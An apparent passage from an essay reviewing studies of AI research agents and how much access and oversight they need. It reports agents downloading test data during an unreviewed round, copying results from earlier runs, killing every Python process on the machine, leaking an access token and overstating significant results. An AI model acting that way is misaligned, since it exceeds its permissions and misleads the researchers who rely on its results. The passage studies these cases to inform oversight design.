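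In DiscoveryAgent's steering mode, before choosing the next hypothesis, the scientist receives the latest report, the accumulated findings and several proposals from another agent, each with a justification and a test plan. The scientist can also question an audit agent about the evidence. Once the scientist has chosen, DiscoveryAgent works alone until it has tested the hypothesis or used up its query allowance.

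This arrangement requires few decisions. In Queen and colleagues' study of home insurance, the agent made 160 queries in seven rounds, so the economist had six chances to redirect it between rounds. In another project, an astronomer guided the agent through 16 rounds, in which it trained 190 versions of a model.

People may also take decisions about plans more seriously than permission requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. The gap is consistent with closer reading, but plans may also contain more to object to.

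Reviews between rounds of work can limit how far an error spreads. Suppose a mistake is equally likely at any of 160 steps and affects every step after it. With no review until the end, the mistake affects an average of about 80 later steps. If the work is split into seven equal rounds, with a review after each that always catches the error, the average falls to about 11. If each review has an independent 50% chance of catching it, the average is about 27. In practice, a scientist who misses an error once may miss it every time, particularly when each report repeats the same faulty summary.

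The computational biologist who worked with DiscoveryAgent also noticed that it often ran many statistical tests and emphasised the significant results, without presenting the work as exploratory. The biologist had to look at the data behind those results before choosing the next step. How well staged access works therefore depends on what the scientist can inspect between rounds.

The middle position also does little to control what code can reach during a round, so it still needs a sandbox, narrow credentials and a log. DiscoveryAgent broke the rules by downloading test data during a round, when nobody was due to review the work.

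### Six days of access and two rejected papers

The main studies that bear on these arguments test what agents can do with a good deal of freedom. None of them ran the same agent with broad access and again with narrow access to see which produced better research.

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main research question of an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

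One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model usage credit, additional computing credit, full access to a virtual machine, and the open web. It ran in OpenClaw, the framework used in *Agents of Chaos*.

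The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People had to fix one bug in OpenClaw, and they extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about the engineering, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

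The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures.

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what merits publication | They drew broad negative conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Uncreative responses to weaknesses | They answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims |
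| Poor backtracking | One rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then never tried a new one, with 110 hours left |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both left more than half their model credit unspent, and one declared the work complete seven hours early |
| Instruction drift | Both exceeded the page limit, and one planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five |

These results are mainly evidence about the agents' ability. The agents had wide access and didn't use all of it, so limits on access can't explain the rejections. The results also don't show that tighter restrictions would have helped. They do make it less likely that tools, money and time are enough for open-ended research. The same group had found a more favourable result in software. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, 2026) describes an agent that built and published an iPhone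 app with only one avoidable manual intervention.

The logs contain a little evidence about access. One agent saved an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository. The researchers found no significant gaming of the results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But two runs are too small a sample to judge rare or even fairly common harms. If half of all such runs caused serious harm, two runs would still have a 25% chance of causing none.

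Two papers are also too few to represent AI research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly into a runaway superintelligence, and that this could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. To counter this, they included collaborators with other views and released their reviews and most of the logs. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early beliefs.

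A second run on the alarm question used GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. The agent found a more realistic dataset but repeated many of the failures. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. The repeated failures make it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the original ones.

The researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the researchers were seeking special access. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, which passed Lee and colleagues' integrity check far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

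### One success in fifteen attempts

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used research tasks whose results are easier to measure. They took five well-regarded machine-learning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, leaving its data, scoring programs and the older methods it had improved on. An agent running GPT-5 then had to invent a method that beat the older ones. For each attempt, it had 12 hours, $10 of model use and one graphics processor, and it could search the web except for pages about the papers.

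The agent beat the strongest older method in 1 of 15 attempts and completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks. In the successful attempt, it produced a method for explaining a model's predictions from data recorded over time. This method scored 31% higher than the older one on one measure and 8% lower on the other, for an average gain of 11.5%. It also beat the original paper's method on the benchmark's combined score.

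More time and money didn't make the agent succeed more often. Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and giving the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the results. Even when Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of each missing method, it failed to beat the older method on any of the five main tasks, often because it couldn't get the idea working in code. Like the shadow evaluations, these results point to limits in agents' ability.

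One variation did give the agent a new capability, a tool for running several experiments at once, but the agent usually performed worse with it. On one task the agent saw empty logs, assumed its three jobs had failed, and cancelled them after 52 minutes. This is modest evidence that an extra tool can hurt an agent that doesn't know how to use it, though results varied so much between attempts that the size of the effect is uncertain.

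In one run, Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, searched the computer for data it couldn't generate, found folders from five earlier runs and copied their results. In another, it tried to stop duplicate programs but shut down every Python program on the computer, including its own. Neither case required internet access, and a separate environment for each run would have limited both. Garikaparthi and colleagues fixed the copying problem before their final runs.

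The study also tested GPT-5.2-Codex, which had similar limitations. All three models are several releases old, so the 1-in-15 rate is weak evidence of how often a current model would succeed.

### Steered and autonomous DiscoveryAgent

Queen and colleagues come closest to testing the idea of giving agents freedom in stages. They did two runs on the protein task, and the median correlation was 0.551 with a machine-learning scientist's steering and 0.531 without it.

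The scientist's guidance clearly changed the agent's approach. With guidance, the agent trained a model directly on measured effects of protein changes, whereas alone it combined the scores of existing models. Correlation was on average 0.038 higher with guidance across the 217 sets of measurements (p = 0.0006). That test accounts for variation between proteins but not between runs, and there was only one run of each kind.

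The runs also used different models to write code. The autonomous run used Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout, while the steered run used the stronger Opus 4.6 for its first eight rounds and was allowed more queries near the end. In a separate coding agent on the same task, replacing Sonnet with Opus raised the median correlation from 0.505 to 0.530. That increase, which could be due to chance, is slightly larger than the gap between the steered and autonomous runs. But the steered run beat the Opus coding agent, so the stronger model may not be the whole explanation. Queen and colleagues don't attribute the steered run's advantage to steering alone.

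Both runs used the same kinds of tools, so the comparison is about who chooses the next question, not how much the code can access. The study doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. A model that chooses better hypotheses might gain less from a scientist's help, or might make better use of it.

### One researcher's agent over 115 days

The longest of these studies, *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026), has no comparison group. Alzahrani, a physician and public health researcher, used an agent for manuscripts, teaching, software and administration over 115 days, from the end of January to late May 2026. The agent had access to a shell, files, outside services and scheduled jobs, and by the end the system held 502 memory-related files.

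This broad access came with rules on acting outside the workspace, handling credentials, checking citations, and safeguards for deploying software. Some rules came from experience, including cases where the agent had repeated an action or done something unsafe. Alzahrani kept responsibility for scientific judgement, authorship and public-facing decisions.

Over 96 active days, the agent's memory recorded 482 completed pieces of work (about five a day) and 889 failures, checks, corrections or rule changes (about nine a day). The second figure includes successful checks as well as failures, and Alzahrani identified the events partly by searching for keywords, so it isn't an error rate. The logs also contain 8,059 user-side messages, or about 84 per active day, so the agent was not working unsupervised.

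Alzahrani describes the result as "capacity expansion, not proven labor substitution". Alzahrani gave the agent a wider range of tasks as it gained tools and memory, and the amount of interaction gave no evidence that human effort fell. One person designed the system, used it, analysed the logs and benefited from the work. The study also didn't systematically count abandoned projects.

The study shows that a researcher can give an agent wide technical freedom for months while limiting its outside actions. It can't show whether those limits prevented harm or how the agent would have behaved without them. It also didn't compare models, and its observations end before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June.
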